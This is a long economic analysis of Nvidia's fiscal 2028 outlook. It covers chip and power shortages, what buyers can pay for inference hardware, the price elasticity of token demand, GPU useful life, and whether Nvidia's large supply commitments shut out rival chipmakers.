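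Nvidia's forecast of about $740 billion in sales for fiscal 2028 would include around $690 billion for data centers if their share stayed the same as in the October quarter. At Nvidia's estimate of $40 billion in sales per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, customers would need about 17 gigawatts of new capacity that year. They would need more if some bought the older Grace Blackwell systems, which bring in less revenue per gigawatt. Nvidia expects the specialist AI clouds it supplies to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The first phase of the planned campus in Ohio, at 4.25 gigawatts, would provide a quarter of the 17 gigawatts.

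Power doesn't yet seem to be the tightest limit for the largest cloud companies. TSMC's management said in January that these companies had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck. TSMC has since sent teams to inspect construction and power at American data centers, and it reported in October that the results were good. TSMC wants to sell chips, but it has good reason to check carefully, because it would be left with too many factories if its customers couldn't use what they ordered.

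Cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time that Grace Blackwell took, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. That speed is further evidence that they had powered buildings ready, though the new racks may also be easier to install. Smaller clouds and AI labs probably have more trouble finding such sites. Nvidia helped to secure the Ohio site that OpenAI will use, which would probably not have been necessary if sites were easy to find.

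### When supply could catch up

Huang told Patel that no bottleneck lasts longer than two or three years. Others expect the shortage to last longer. In April, techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* forecast that supply would stay tight for three more years, until about spring 2029. Wei's estimates for building and ramping up a factory add up to three to five years. In July, Wei expected demand to remain very strong until "probably 2029, 2030", though he allowed for a dip before then.

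The disagreement is partly about which level of demand supply has to meet in those two or three years. Suppliers may well be able to meet today's demand by then, but demand will have changed. If new capacity takes three years to build and suppliers plan for demand to grow by 30% a year, they will end up with 2.2 times today's capacity. If demand grows by 40% a year instead, it will reach 2.7 times today's level, and supply will fall 20% short even if every factory opens on time. If demand grows by only 20% a year, the industry will have 27% more capacity than it needs.

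TSMC reduces the risk of a glut by planning for less demand than its customers forecast. Wei said that each customer gives an honest forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth". This caution also prolongs the shortage.

If demand keeps growing quickly, supply probably won't catch up before 2028, and will most likely do so between 2028 and 2030. Weaker demand could end the shortage much sooner, since customers can cancel plans faster than anyone can build a factory. Asian chip stocks fell sharply in October because investors doubted whether AI companies could keep paying for their expansion. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares had dropped more than 36% in the month to November 17, although Huang also resigned during that period. TSMC, however, says demand exceeds supply even after it allows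 for its customers' finances and access to power.

### Signs that the shortage is easing

The shortage will have eased when buyers can get computing without a long wait or an unusually high price. One measure is delivery time, and Manufacturing Dive reported that Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had lengthened the wait for their AI servers.

| Measure | What easing would look like | Latest reading |
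|---|---|---|
| Delivery times | Buyers wait only as long as a system takes to build | Waits had lengthened at Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (Manufacturing Dive, 2026) |
| GPU rental prices | The hourly rate for a given GPU falls faster than its age would explain | Every cloud was using its Nvidia GPUs fully, but Nvidia gave no rates (August 2026) |
| Memory contract prices | Prices in new supply contracts fall | Prices were rising, and Nvidia expected further increases into 2027 (August 2026) |
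| Inventories | Stocks grow faster than sales, with no product launch to explain it | TSMC's fell from 87 to 82 days of stock in the third quarter of 2026; Nvidia's rose to $32 billion in July |

The rental evidence is the weakest because it comes from Nvidia and because a cloud company can keep all its GPUs busy by cutting its rates. Nvidia's inventory is also hard to interpret because the company was stocking up for the launch of Vera Rubin. It equaled about 120 days of costs at the July quarter's pace, which might look like a glut at another time. TSMC attributed the decline in its own inventory to higher wafer shipments.

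These measures may not change at the same time. Delivery times and inventories reflect the supply of chips, while rental prices reflect the supply of chips that are installed and running. If chips become plentiful but power stays scarce, delivery times will shorten and unsold systems may pile up, yet rental prices could stay high. Buyers would then care most about how much work a chip does per watt, and would pay more for an efficient one. If delivery times and rental prices both fall, computing capacity has become plentiful, and Nvidia's prices will come under much more pressure.

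## How inference revenue limits what buyers will pay

Nvidia's margin could fall even if demand for inference keeps growing, though forecasts of its profits often assume that this growth will protect the margin. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the usual premise that demand for AI computing is close to infinite, so businesses will either pay more for smarter models or use far more of them. Even if that is right, demand determines only how many systems Nvidia can sell and the most a buyer can afford to pay for one. How close to that maximum Nvidia can set its price depends on competition.

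### The most a buyer can pay

A system used for inference earns money by producing tokens. If we leave out the return that investors expect, which lowers the result, the most a buyer can pay is:

Maximum price = years of useful life × (tokens sold per year × revenue per token − yearly running costs) − share of the building

As an illustration, suppose an accelerator sells 50 billion tokens a year at $1 per million, which brings in $50,000. Electricity, staff and repairs cost $10,000 a year, leaving $40,000 a year, or $160,000 over the accelerator's four-year life. After subtracting $20,000 for its share of the building, the buyer breaks even by paying $140,000 for the accelerator.

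| Case | Maximum price |
|---|---|
| Starting point | $140,000 |
| Revenue per token falls by 20% | $100,000 |
| The accelerator sells 20% fewer tokens | $100,000 |
| The accelerator lasts three years instead of four | $100,000 |
| Running costs rise by 20% | $132,000 |

Owners can sell far fewer tokens than their accelerators could produce. Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks its customers' AI spending, looked for signs of agents working around the clock. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) reports that businesses' token use is stable through the workweek and falls sharply on weekends, like their other card spending. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that customers can't store or resell tokens, so capacity that sits idle on Saturday can't serve Monday's customers. Owners can use some of the idle capacity for training or jobs that aren't urgent.

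Chip owners also have to choose between producing more tokens in total and producing them faster for each user. In Sequoia's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the firm's founder, gives a hypothetical example in which the same hardware might produce 1,000 tokens per second in total for 100 users with slow service, or 250 per second for one user with fast service. The fast tokens would have to sell for four times as much each to bring in the same revenue. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang similarly said that extra hardware for speed pays off when the users are expensive software engineers, but not when most are on a free tier.

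Revenue per token varies even more. In April 2026, Ramp found that businesses paid from $0.07 per million tokens for one small OpenAI model to $2.31 for an older, larger one. AI companies can't spend all this revenue on hardware, because they also have to pay researchers and train the next model.

### What efficiency is worth when power is limited

Where a site can't get more power, the buyer's revenue depends on how many tokens each watt produces. Suppose a site would earn 300 over its life with Nvidia's systems, and a rival's systems produce 20% fewer tokens per watt. The site would earn only 240 with the rival's systems, so they would have to cost 60 less for the buyer to make the same profit. If token prices fall and the site's lifetime revenue with Nvidia drops to 150, it would earn 120 with the rival's systems, which would have to cost only 30 less.

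Strong inference demand therefore lets Nvidia charge a larger premium for efficiency. The effect on Nvidia's margin also depends on the rival's price. In the table, Nvidia's assumed cost of making enough systems for the site is 25.

| Lifetime revenue with Nvidia | Rival's price | Nvidia's highest price | Nvidia's gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40 | 100 | 75% |
| 300 | 20 | 80 | 69% |
| 150 | 40 | 70 | 64% |
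| 150 | 20 | 50 | 50% |

In the first row, the buyer spends 100 on systems that bring in 300, so Nvidia could charge much more than 100 if it had no rival. The other 200 covers running costs, the building and the buyer's profit. That profit gives other companies a reason to build more sites, which lowers token prices and moves revenue toward the lower rows.

In the first row of the table, a rival chip that is 20% worse than Nvidia's has to sell for 60% less, because the buyer also has to pay for the site. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel left out that cost when he suggested to Huang that, with Nvidia's margins at 70%, a rival only has to be "not more than 70% worse". Earlier in the interview, Huang said that a one-gigawatt data center should produce as many tokens as possible, and that Nvidia gets the most tokens per watt. If he is wrong about Nvidia's lead, its price premium disappears, however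 strong demand is.

The premium also shrinks if power becomes plentiful, because a buyer could then make up for the rival's lower efficiency by building a site 25% larger. If land, power equipment and the building cost 16 for a normal site, excluding electricity, and the rival charges 40 for enough systems to fill it, the larger site costs 70 in total. Nvidia can then charge at most 54 for systems that fill the normal site. Its margin would be 54% instead of 75%, even though demand for tokens hasn't changed. The end of the power shortage could therefore matter as much to Nvidia as the end of the chip shortage. Stratechery asked Huang whether Nvidia was the biggest beneficiary of scarcity, partly because its chips use power efficiently, and he credited the company's size and planning.

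### What happens when tokens get cheaper

Nvidia promises that each new generation of chips will greatly reduce the cost of a token. Whether that increases or reduces spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%.

If the cost and price of a token halve and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers use 2.8 times as many tokens and spend about 41% more. With an elasticity of 0.7, they use 1.6 times as many and spend about 19% less. (Spending is multiplied by 2 raised to the power (elasticity − 1).) If the halving comes from hardware that produces twice as many tokens, the number of systems customers need changes by the same percentages. An elasticity above one would therefore let Nvidia improve its chips without shrinking its market. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently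 increases total use of it.

The best published estimate of the price elasticity of demand is very close to one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied daily token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers with many models. Several companies there offer the same open-source model at different prices, so comparing them holds model quality fixed. The estimated elasticity was 1.08 with controls for differences among models, and 1.11 with added controls for lasting differences among the companies that offer each model.

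At an elasticity of 1.11, halving the price would raise spending by about 8%. But the standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.5, the two values in the example above. The estimate also includes customers switching between sellers of the same model, who account for much of the business a seller gains by cutting its price. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller, and that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't operate in the short run. They leave open the possibility that it operates over years, as companies find new uses for cheap tokens.

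Demand responded much more strongly to a price cut in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and OpenRouter together discounted two new models, Luna by 90% and Terra by 60%, for most of a 19-day period. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose to 13.8 times its earlier level for Luna and 5.6 times for Terra. At the discounted prices, customers spent about 38% more on Luna and 124% more on Terra, which implies elasticities of roughly 1.1 and 1.9.

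Those figures also overstate the response of the whole market. About three-quarters of the two models' gain in share came from other companies' models. The two models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discounts began, so their use was probably growing anyway. Their use was 38% higher in the six days after OpenRouter's discount expired than during it, whereas customers who respond only to price would have cut back. OpenAI's own price cuts did stay in place over those six days.

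Ramp's data, which cover a broader group of businesses, show that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month, while AI spending rose 1.65% in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). If all of that spending was on tokens, customers used about 29% more of them, which would imply an elasticity of about 1.07. But token use would probably have grown somewhat even at a constant price, so the true elasticity was likely below one. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that small developers respond strongly to prices while companies that have built AI into their products respond much less, which is one reason to expect elasticity to fall further.

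### Token prices and volumes

The price of a given level of model quality has been falling quickly for years. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its original level in two years. But the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly steady in 2025 because they kept moving to better models. OpenRouter alone handled more than 100 trillion tokens that year.

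The average price also fell in 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the effective price per million tokens at $1.15 in March and $0.68 in early September, a fall of 41%. The decline came partly from price cuts and partly from customers choosing cheaper models, in some cases because their employers had made those models the default. Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in one day in July and credited another of its models with finding the savings. AIMultiple, an industry research site, calculates that the launch price of OpenAI's next-generation GPT-6 Sol in September was 64% lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

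Prices haven't fallen everywhere. Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on December 1, according to Willison. Many customers still pay for the best models, which accounted for 69.5% of October spending in Kharazian's data. Anthropic charged businesses nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI for most of 2026, although Roytburg quotes Kharazian as saying its pricing power is "wearing down".

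Cheaper tokens don't necessarily reduce what a buyer can pay for a new system. If a new system produces ten times as many tokens as the last one, and each token sells for a tenth as much, it earns the same revenue as the last one did. Dylan Patel told Sequoia that the cost of a given quality of output had been falling about 60-fold a year, with more of the gain coming from better models than from hardware. The prices businesses pay have fallen more slowly, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because businesses keep changing which models they use. Falling prices are a bigger problem for systems already in use, which can increase their output only through better software.

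### Whether AI companies can keep paying

Anthropic's revenue has grown fast enough to support heavy spending on computing. It grew 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, then reached $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Fortune reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

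Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. (Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes.) Those contracts are good evidence of what computing is worth during a shortage, because Anthropic chose to pay a high price rather than turn customers away. But the extra money goes first to the capacity's owner, and it reaches Nvidia only if Nvidia can charge that owner more for its next systems. Anthropic would also have little reason to renew the contracts once cheaper capacity was available.

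Anthropic's growth is slowing in dollars as well as in percentage. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.5 billion in the third. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) links the slowdown to the heaviest corporate users of AI, whose spending peaked in July. Price cuts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing quickly.

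OpenAI depends much more on investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Revenue therefore covered less than half of OpenAI's costs. As long as investors expect such a company to become profitable, it can pay more for computing than its current inference revenue would justify. But investors can change their minds quickly. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reports that in October, some investors who met Anthropic before its planned share sale thought slower growth would force it to restrain its valuation.

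Both companies earn most of their business revenue from a small group of customers. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of it, and that most of those are technology, finance and technical-services firms backed by venture capital. The median firm in this top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. Spending outside the top group is growing slowly so far, though it could grow a lot if other firms catch up. Engineering teams still account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

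Nvidia's fiscal 2028 forecast requires far more revenue from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic earn today. Huang told Stratechery that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and the building. The forecast implies 17 gigawatts of new capacity, which would cost about $850 billion to $1 trillion. If the equipment lasts five years and the buildings last 20, customers have to earn roughly $150 billion a year to recover that cost, before electricity, staff and any return on the investment. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate, and they also have to pay for the capacity they already use.

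That comparison leaves out a lot of demand. Hyperscalers use accelerators to improve advertising, search and other products that already make money, and they rent accelerators to thousands of other companies. Their existing businesses also let them wait longer for a return than a startup can. But even they may not be able to pay for all their planned investment out of current earnings. Amazon said in February 2026 that it planned to invest about $200 billion that year, after its operations brought in about $140 billion of cash in 2025. Its operating cash flow would have to grow by more than 40% to cover the plan.

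Smaller cloud companies have less room for error because many of them borrow to build data centers before they have tenants. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley warned up to $300 billion of bonds financing such projects could be vulnerable if token prices fall too far. Nvidia's investments and guarantees help some of these buyers, but they don't increase what the buyers earn from inference.

### How long a GPU stays useful

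A company that buys a $120,000 accelerator and expects it to last six years records a depreciation cost of $20,000 a year. If it expects three years of use, it records $40,000 a year. This estimate changes the company's reported profit but not the cash it has spent. The accelerator's actual life matters much more, because it determines how many years of revenue the buyer has to recover the price.

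The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were inflating their profits by overstating how long their servers last, given that Nvidia replaces its products every two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still heavily used. The technology companies had already disagreed in early 2025, when Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half years.

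Most GPUs stop being worth running before they break. If token prices fall by 40% a year and software doesn't improve, the accelerator that earns $50,000 in its first year and costs $10,000 a year to run will earn $30,000 in its second year, $18,000 in its third and about $10,800 in its fourth. In the fifth year, its revenue no longer covers its running costs. After subtracting the cost of the building, the most a buyer can pay for it is about $49,000 rather than $140,000. If better software lets it produce 30% more tokens each year, its revenue covers its running costs for seven years, and the maximum price is about $97,000.

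Some of the best evidence that GPUs have a short useful life comes from the improvements Nvidia advertises. Huang told Patel that customers could count on the cost of a token falling tenfold every year. If prices fall as fast, a system will earn only a small fraction of its original revenue per token within a year or two. Dylan Patel told Sequoia that Nvidia's Blackwell generation ran a DeepSeek model about 30 times as efficiently as the previous generation, Hopper, when each was fully optimized. He added that AI companies design new models around new chips, and that these models run poorly on old ones. Where power is limited, an owner may even replace GPUs that still make money, because new ones would earn much more from the same electricity.

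Software improvements and varied demand favor a longer useful life for GPUs. Huang said that Nvidia's engineers often make a customer's model run two or three times as fast on hardware the customer already owns, including Hopper. Plenty of work also doesn't need the newest models. Demirer and colleagues ranked tokens on OpenRouter by the intelligence of the model that produced them and found that even the 90th percentile was well below the best available. Older GPUs can run many of the smaller models that handle this work.

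The heavy use of old GPUs today is weaker evidence for longer depreciation schedules than it looks, because customers who can't get new systems will rent old ones. If old GPUs still earn well above their running costs once new systems are easy to buy, the longer schedules are probably right.

A longer useful life raises the price that a buyer can justify paying Nvidia for a system, but it also keeps old systems on the market. If Nvidia sold the same number of systems every year and each lasted six years instead of three, twice as many would eventually be in use, and customers could more easily put off buying new ones.

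## Purchase commitments as a barrier to rivals and a risk to Nvidia

A rival can profit from demand for accelerators only if it can get memory, wafers and packaging. Nvidia has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on these inputs. These commitments may leave less supply for competitors, but Nvidia will have to honor many of them even if its own customers stop buying.

### What Nvidia has promised to buy

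Nvidia's supply commitments grew almost eightfold in a year, while its quarterly revenue doubled. The commitments were $50.3 billion in October 2025, when quarterly revenue was $57.0 billion, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*. Three months later they were $95.2 billion, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*. The last column of the table divides the commitments by Nvidia's direct costs in the same quarter.

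| End of quarter | Supply commitments ($ billion) | Quarterly revenue ($ billion) | Quarters of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | 95.2 | 68.1 | 5.6 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 81.6 | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 96.2 | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 115.8 | 13.4 |

Nvidia expects its costs to grow quickly, so at the rate implied by its fiscal 2028 forecast, the October total would cover about two years of purchases rather than more than three.

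Nvidia said that the $160 billion increase in the July quarter came mainly from memory. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026), a story from the Korean news agency Yonhap, attributes the increase to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The dollar figures exaggerate how much extra memory Nvidia has secured. If the price of memory rises by 40% and Nvidia signs for two and a half years instead of one, its commitment grows 3.5-fold even though it will receive no more memory each year.

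Of the $279 billion in July, $92 billion was due by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and only $12 billion after that. According to Kerravala, Kress said in November that Nvidia's supply agreements run through the end of the decade. Either the newer contracts last longer, or the agreements for later years don't yet oblige Nvidia to buy much.

The $92 billion is more than Nvidia needs for the systems it is selling. Its direct costs for the six months to January 2027 should be about $66 billion, based on its October results and its forecast for the January quarter. The other $26 billion or so would go into inventory or advance payments for capacity. That isn't alarming for a company whose costs should average around $50 billion a quarter in the following year, but it would be if that growth didn't come.

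Nvidia's commitments also cover less well-known parts of the supply chain. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that in October Nvidia reserved capacity through 2028 with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. A November release, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, describes several agreements in more detail. Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level, with the new capacity due in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia is paying Amkor partly in advance under packaging agreements worth nearly $3 billion. It is also providing billions of dollars to Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), another packaging company, for capacity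 that will be dedicated to Nvidia by mid-2029.

It is unclear how much of these commitments Nvidia could cancel, because the July schedule doesn't separate the flexible ones from the firm ones. Nvidia has said in its annual reports that some manufacturing agreements let it cancel, reschedule or adjust its requirements until it places firm orders, but also that it places orders it can't cancel and pays deposits to secure supply.

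Nvidia's quarterly report to regulators, the 10-Q, should explain the October commitments more fully, but Nvidia missed the filing deadline and still had not filed the report as of December 5. ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) attributes the delay to weaknesses in the company's internal controls over financial reporting. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, Nvidia also says that an earlier opinion on those controls by its auditor, PwC, no longer holds. The weak controls are a reason to trust the $390 billion less than an ordinary figure from Nvidia's accounts, though they don't show that it is wrong.

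Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* seems to count several kinds of obligation as guarantees. In July Nvidia reported $366 billion of commitments for its own business, including the $279 billion for supply, plus $56 billion of cloud and lease agreements to support customers and $108.5 billion of guarantees. These add up to about $530 billion, so guarantees make up only a fifth of the total. The article also gives the increase in supply commitments in one quarter as almost $250 billion, well above the $160 billion that Nvidia reported.

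### How an early order can shut out a rival

Suppose the memory makers can produce enough HBM for 100 systems next year. Nvidia is confident it can sell 60, so it commits a year ahead to buy memory for 60. Large cloud companies commit to buy memory for another 30 systems that use their custom chips. A new company then finishes a chip as good as Nvidia's and finds customers for 20 systems. It can get memory for at most 10, and it has to outbid everyone else who ordered late. It could try to order earlier, but it has no customers until it has a working chip, and few suppliers would build a factory based only on its promise to buy.

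Nvidia can place early orders more easily than most rivals because of its size. AMD's total revenue in 2025 was about $35 billion, less than a tenth of Nvidia's supply commitments in October 2026. Even Nvidia had only $56.6 billion in cash and similar assets in July, too little to cover all of its commitments. It relies on selling the systems to pay for the parts, which a company with uncertain sales could not safely do.

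Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's procurement "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity at TSMC". The growth in Nvidia's purchase commitments is poor evidence for that, because it came mainly from memory orders. Nvidia is also the biggest customer for TSMC's 3-nanometer process, but that doesn't show that it reserved wafers to keep them from others.

### Contracts or trust

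In the April interview, Huang told Patel that some of Nvidia's commitments are explicit and others implicit. The explicit ones are the purchases Nvidia reports. The implicit ones are more like informal understandings. Huang tells suppliers' chief executives how large he expects the market to become, and they invest because they believe Nvidia can sell what they make. This fits his remark that Nvidia has no legal contract with TSMC, though he presumably meant a long-term contract, since individual wafer orders would normally be binding.

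On this reading, Nvidia's advantage is that suppliers trust its forecasts. The investor Gavin Baker makes a related argument about customers. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia underwrites its own demand*, reports that Baker sees Nvidia's strategy as a formidable moat. Liang also suggests that underwriting demand may be harder to copy than Nvidia's chips. A supplier can build for Nvidia with more confidence if Nvidia also helps customers buy.

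If Nvidia's advantage comes from its purchase contracts, a rich competitor can copy it by signing its own, and the advantage ends when Nvidia's contracts expire. If it comes from suppliers' trust, a competitor first has to show over several years that it buys what it said it would buy. With that trust, Nvidia would still get new capacity sooner than others after its present contracts expire, but only while its forecasts remained accurate.

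Suppliers no longer seem willing to build for Nvidia on the basis of a forecast alone. If they were, Nvidia would have had little reason to increase its binding commitments so much. Memory makers can sell to many other customers and may want protection against a future glut, while smaller suppliers such as Amkor need money before they can build. TSMC may still be an exception. A claim circulated in November that it had started to demand cash upfront, but Crosscheck's *Nvidia’s “Circular Financing” and the TSMC Cash Squeeze* (2026) rated it unproven.

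### What it takes to exclude a competitor

In *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986), Thomas Krattenmaker and Steven Salop proposed a two-step test for whether a company can profit by making it harder for its rivals to buy what they need. The company's agreements must raise its rivals' costs, and those higher costs must let the company charge more for its own product. If other competitors avoid the cost increase and can expand, they keep prices down and the second step fails.

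In the earlier example, a rival's system costs $20 and sells at cost, and Nvidia can charge $60. Suppose memory makes up $8 of the rival's cost. If Nvidia's reservations make memory 50% more expensive for the rival, the rival has to charge $24 and Nvidia can charge $64. But if Nvidia's buying also raises its own memory cost by $4 per system, its profit per system stays the same. Reserving memory works best for a company that has fixed the price it pays before the increase.

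The increase in 2026 appears to have raised Nvidia's costs too. Nvidia may still pay less than a newcomer would, and a newcomer who can't get memory at any price is worse off than one who has to pay $4 more. So the first step of the test is plausible for small chip companies.

Exclusive contracts are a more direct way of keeping out rivals. In *Naked Exclusion*, Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley (1991) considered a seller that asks customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. A newcomer needs a minimum number of customers to cover its fixed costs. A customer that expects the others to sign gains nothing by refusing, because the newcomer won't survive anyway. All the customers may therefore sign in return for very little, even though they would be better off if they all refused.

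The same reasoning can apply to suppliers. Suppose each of the three memory makers could spare 20 units, and a new chip company needs 30 to recover the cost of its design. If two of the memory makers agree to sell only to Nvidia, the new company can get at most 20 units and gives up. The third memory maker then loses nothing by signing too.

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000), in a comment on *Naked Exclusion*, corrected parts of the original analysis and showed that exclusion doesn't have to rely on customers' failure to coordinate. The company can pay some customers well to sign, which leaves the rest with no alternative worth waiting for. In the memory example, Nvidia would have to compensate two makers but not the third. Such compensation costs less when there are many small parties, each of which matters little. It could be expensive with only three memory makers, because two of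 them would have to give up a valuable customer.

Memory makers also have a strong reason to refuse. If they helped Nvidia eliminate its competitors, fewer buyers would bid for their output, and Nvidia would have more power in the next negotiation. TSMC has the same interest, which is consistent with Wei welcoming a competing packaging method.

The known supply agreements reserve volumes for Nvidia or dedicate production lines to it but, as far as Nvidia has disclosed, don't forbid suppliers from serving other customers. Much of the dedicated capacity is also new. If Kinsus would not have expanded without Nvidia's order, the expansion reduces supply for other buyers only where it uses machines, materials or workers that another substrate maker needed. Reserving existing capacity takes supply from other buyers more directly.

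A clause on the customer side fits the theory more closely. In return for Nvidia's guarantees, the planned Ohio campus will host only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases to OpenAI. Rivals would still have plenty of other places to sell, but many such sites could make it hard for a new chip to reach a profitable scale.

### What rivals have reserved

Nvidia's largest competitors have also secured supply. Broadcom, which develops custom chips with Google and other companies, told investors in March 2026 that it had secured leading-edge wafers, HBM and substrates through 2028. In April it disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of Google's accelerators, and a supply assurance agreement for networking and other parts that could run until 2031. Broadcom's reservations therefore cover some of the supply that Google would otherwise have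 to reserve itself.

Amazon signed a five-year agreement with Marvell in December 2024 covering custom AI products and networking chips. The agreement gives Amazon a supplier, but it doesn't show how much memory or wafer capacity backs it. AMD signed a memorandum with Samsung in March 2026 that includes HBM for its MI455X accelerator. A memorandum is usually less binding than a purchase contract. OpenAI, which is developing its own chip, signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix in October 2025, with a target of up to 900,000 memory wafers a month.

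These agreements weaken the claim that Nvidia has cornered the market. If Nvidia raised its prices, Google and Amazon could make more of their own chips, provided they could get more parts than they had already reserved. They may not be able to in the short run, because everyone is competing for capacity at the same factories. But Nvidia doesn't control the supply that Google and Amazon have already secured, and they can plan their next orders years ahead, as Nvidia does.

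Smaller chip companies are in a worse position, and early orders from Google, Amazon and AMD leave them even less supply than Nvidia's orders alone would. Purchase commitments therefore probably protect the established companies from newcomers more than they protect Nvidia from Google. They support Nvidia's margin mainly by delaying additional competitors, and the Cournot example showed why the number of sellers matters when capacity is limited.

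### Competition inquiries

Several governments have looked into Nvidia's market power. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia and other companies, and was concerned that Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalized buyers who didn't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia said it had not received a subpoena. French authorities raided its local offices in September 2023, and Reuters reported the following July that they were preparing charges. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated antimonopoly law over its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, and said it would investigate further.

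None of these cases appears to have produced a public finding that Nvidia's reservations deny rivals memory or wafers. Nvidia's allocation of finished chips has attracted more attention. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes Huang as having always closely watched how Nvidia divided its chips among cloud customers. That would matter if Nvidia used scarce chips to reward loyalty, but Huang says it fills orders in sequence.

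American law makes it hard to win a case based only on heavy buying. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill owner was accused of bidding up the price of logs to ruin its competitors. The Supreme Court held that the accuser must show that the bidding pushed the buyer's costs above the revenue from its products, and that the buyer was likely to recover its losses later. Nvidia's prices are about four times its costs, so such a claim against it would fail. Courts would apply a different test to agreements that required suppliers or customers to deal only with Nvidia, looking mainly at how much of the market they closed to others.

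### When parts arrive faster than buyers

Nvidia's reservations of memory and wafers block competitors only while those companies can't get enough elsewhere. Once supply is plentiful, Nvidia still has to pay for what it reserved.

Nvidia may already have faced some of that pressure. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia's hardware had become too expensive even for some major cloud providers, just as an "avalanche" of wafers and memory was about to arrive. Huang reportedly responded by increasing financing for smaller cloud companies. The gap between the $92 billion of commitments due by January and the $66 billion of costs could reflect that surge in supply, but it could equally reflect preparation for fast growth.

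Tangermann also relays speculation that Nvidia created an artificial shortage to keep its prices high. The reported financing is weak evidence for that, because it helped more customers buy. Nvidia's inventory doesn't suggest hoarding either, since it rose 22% in the July quarter, only slightly faster than revenue, just before a new product launch. A company can still set its price too high for some buyers without holding back anything it could sell at that price.

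### If memory becomes cheaper than the contract price

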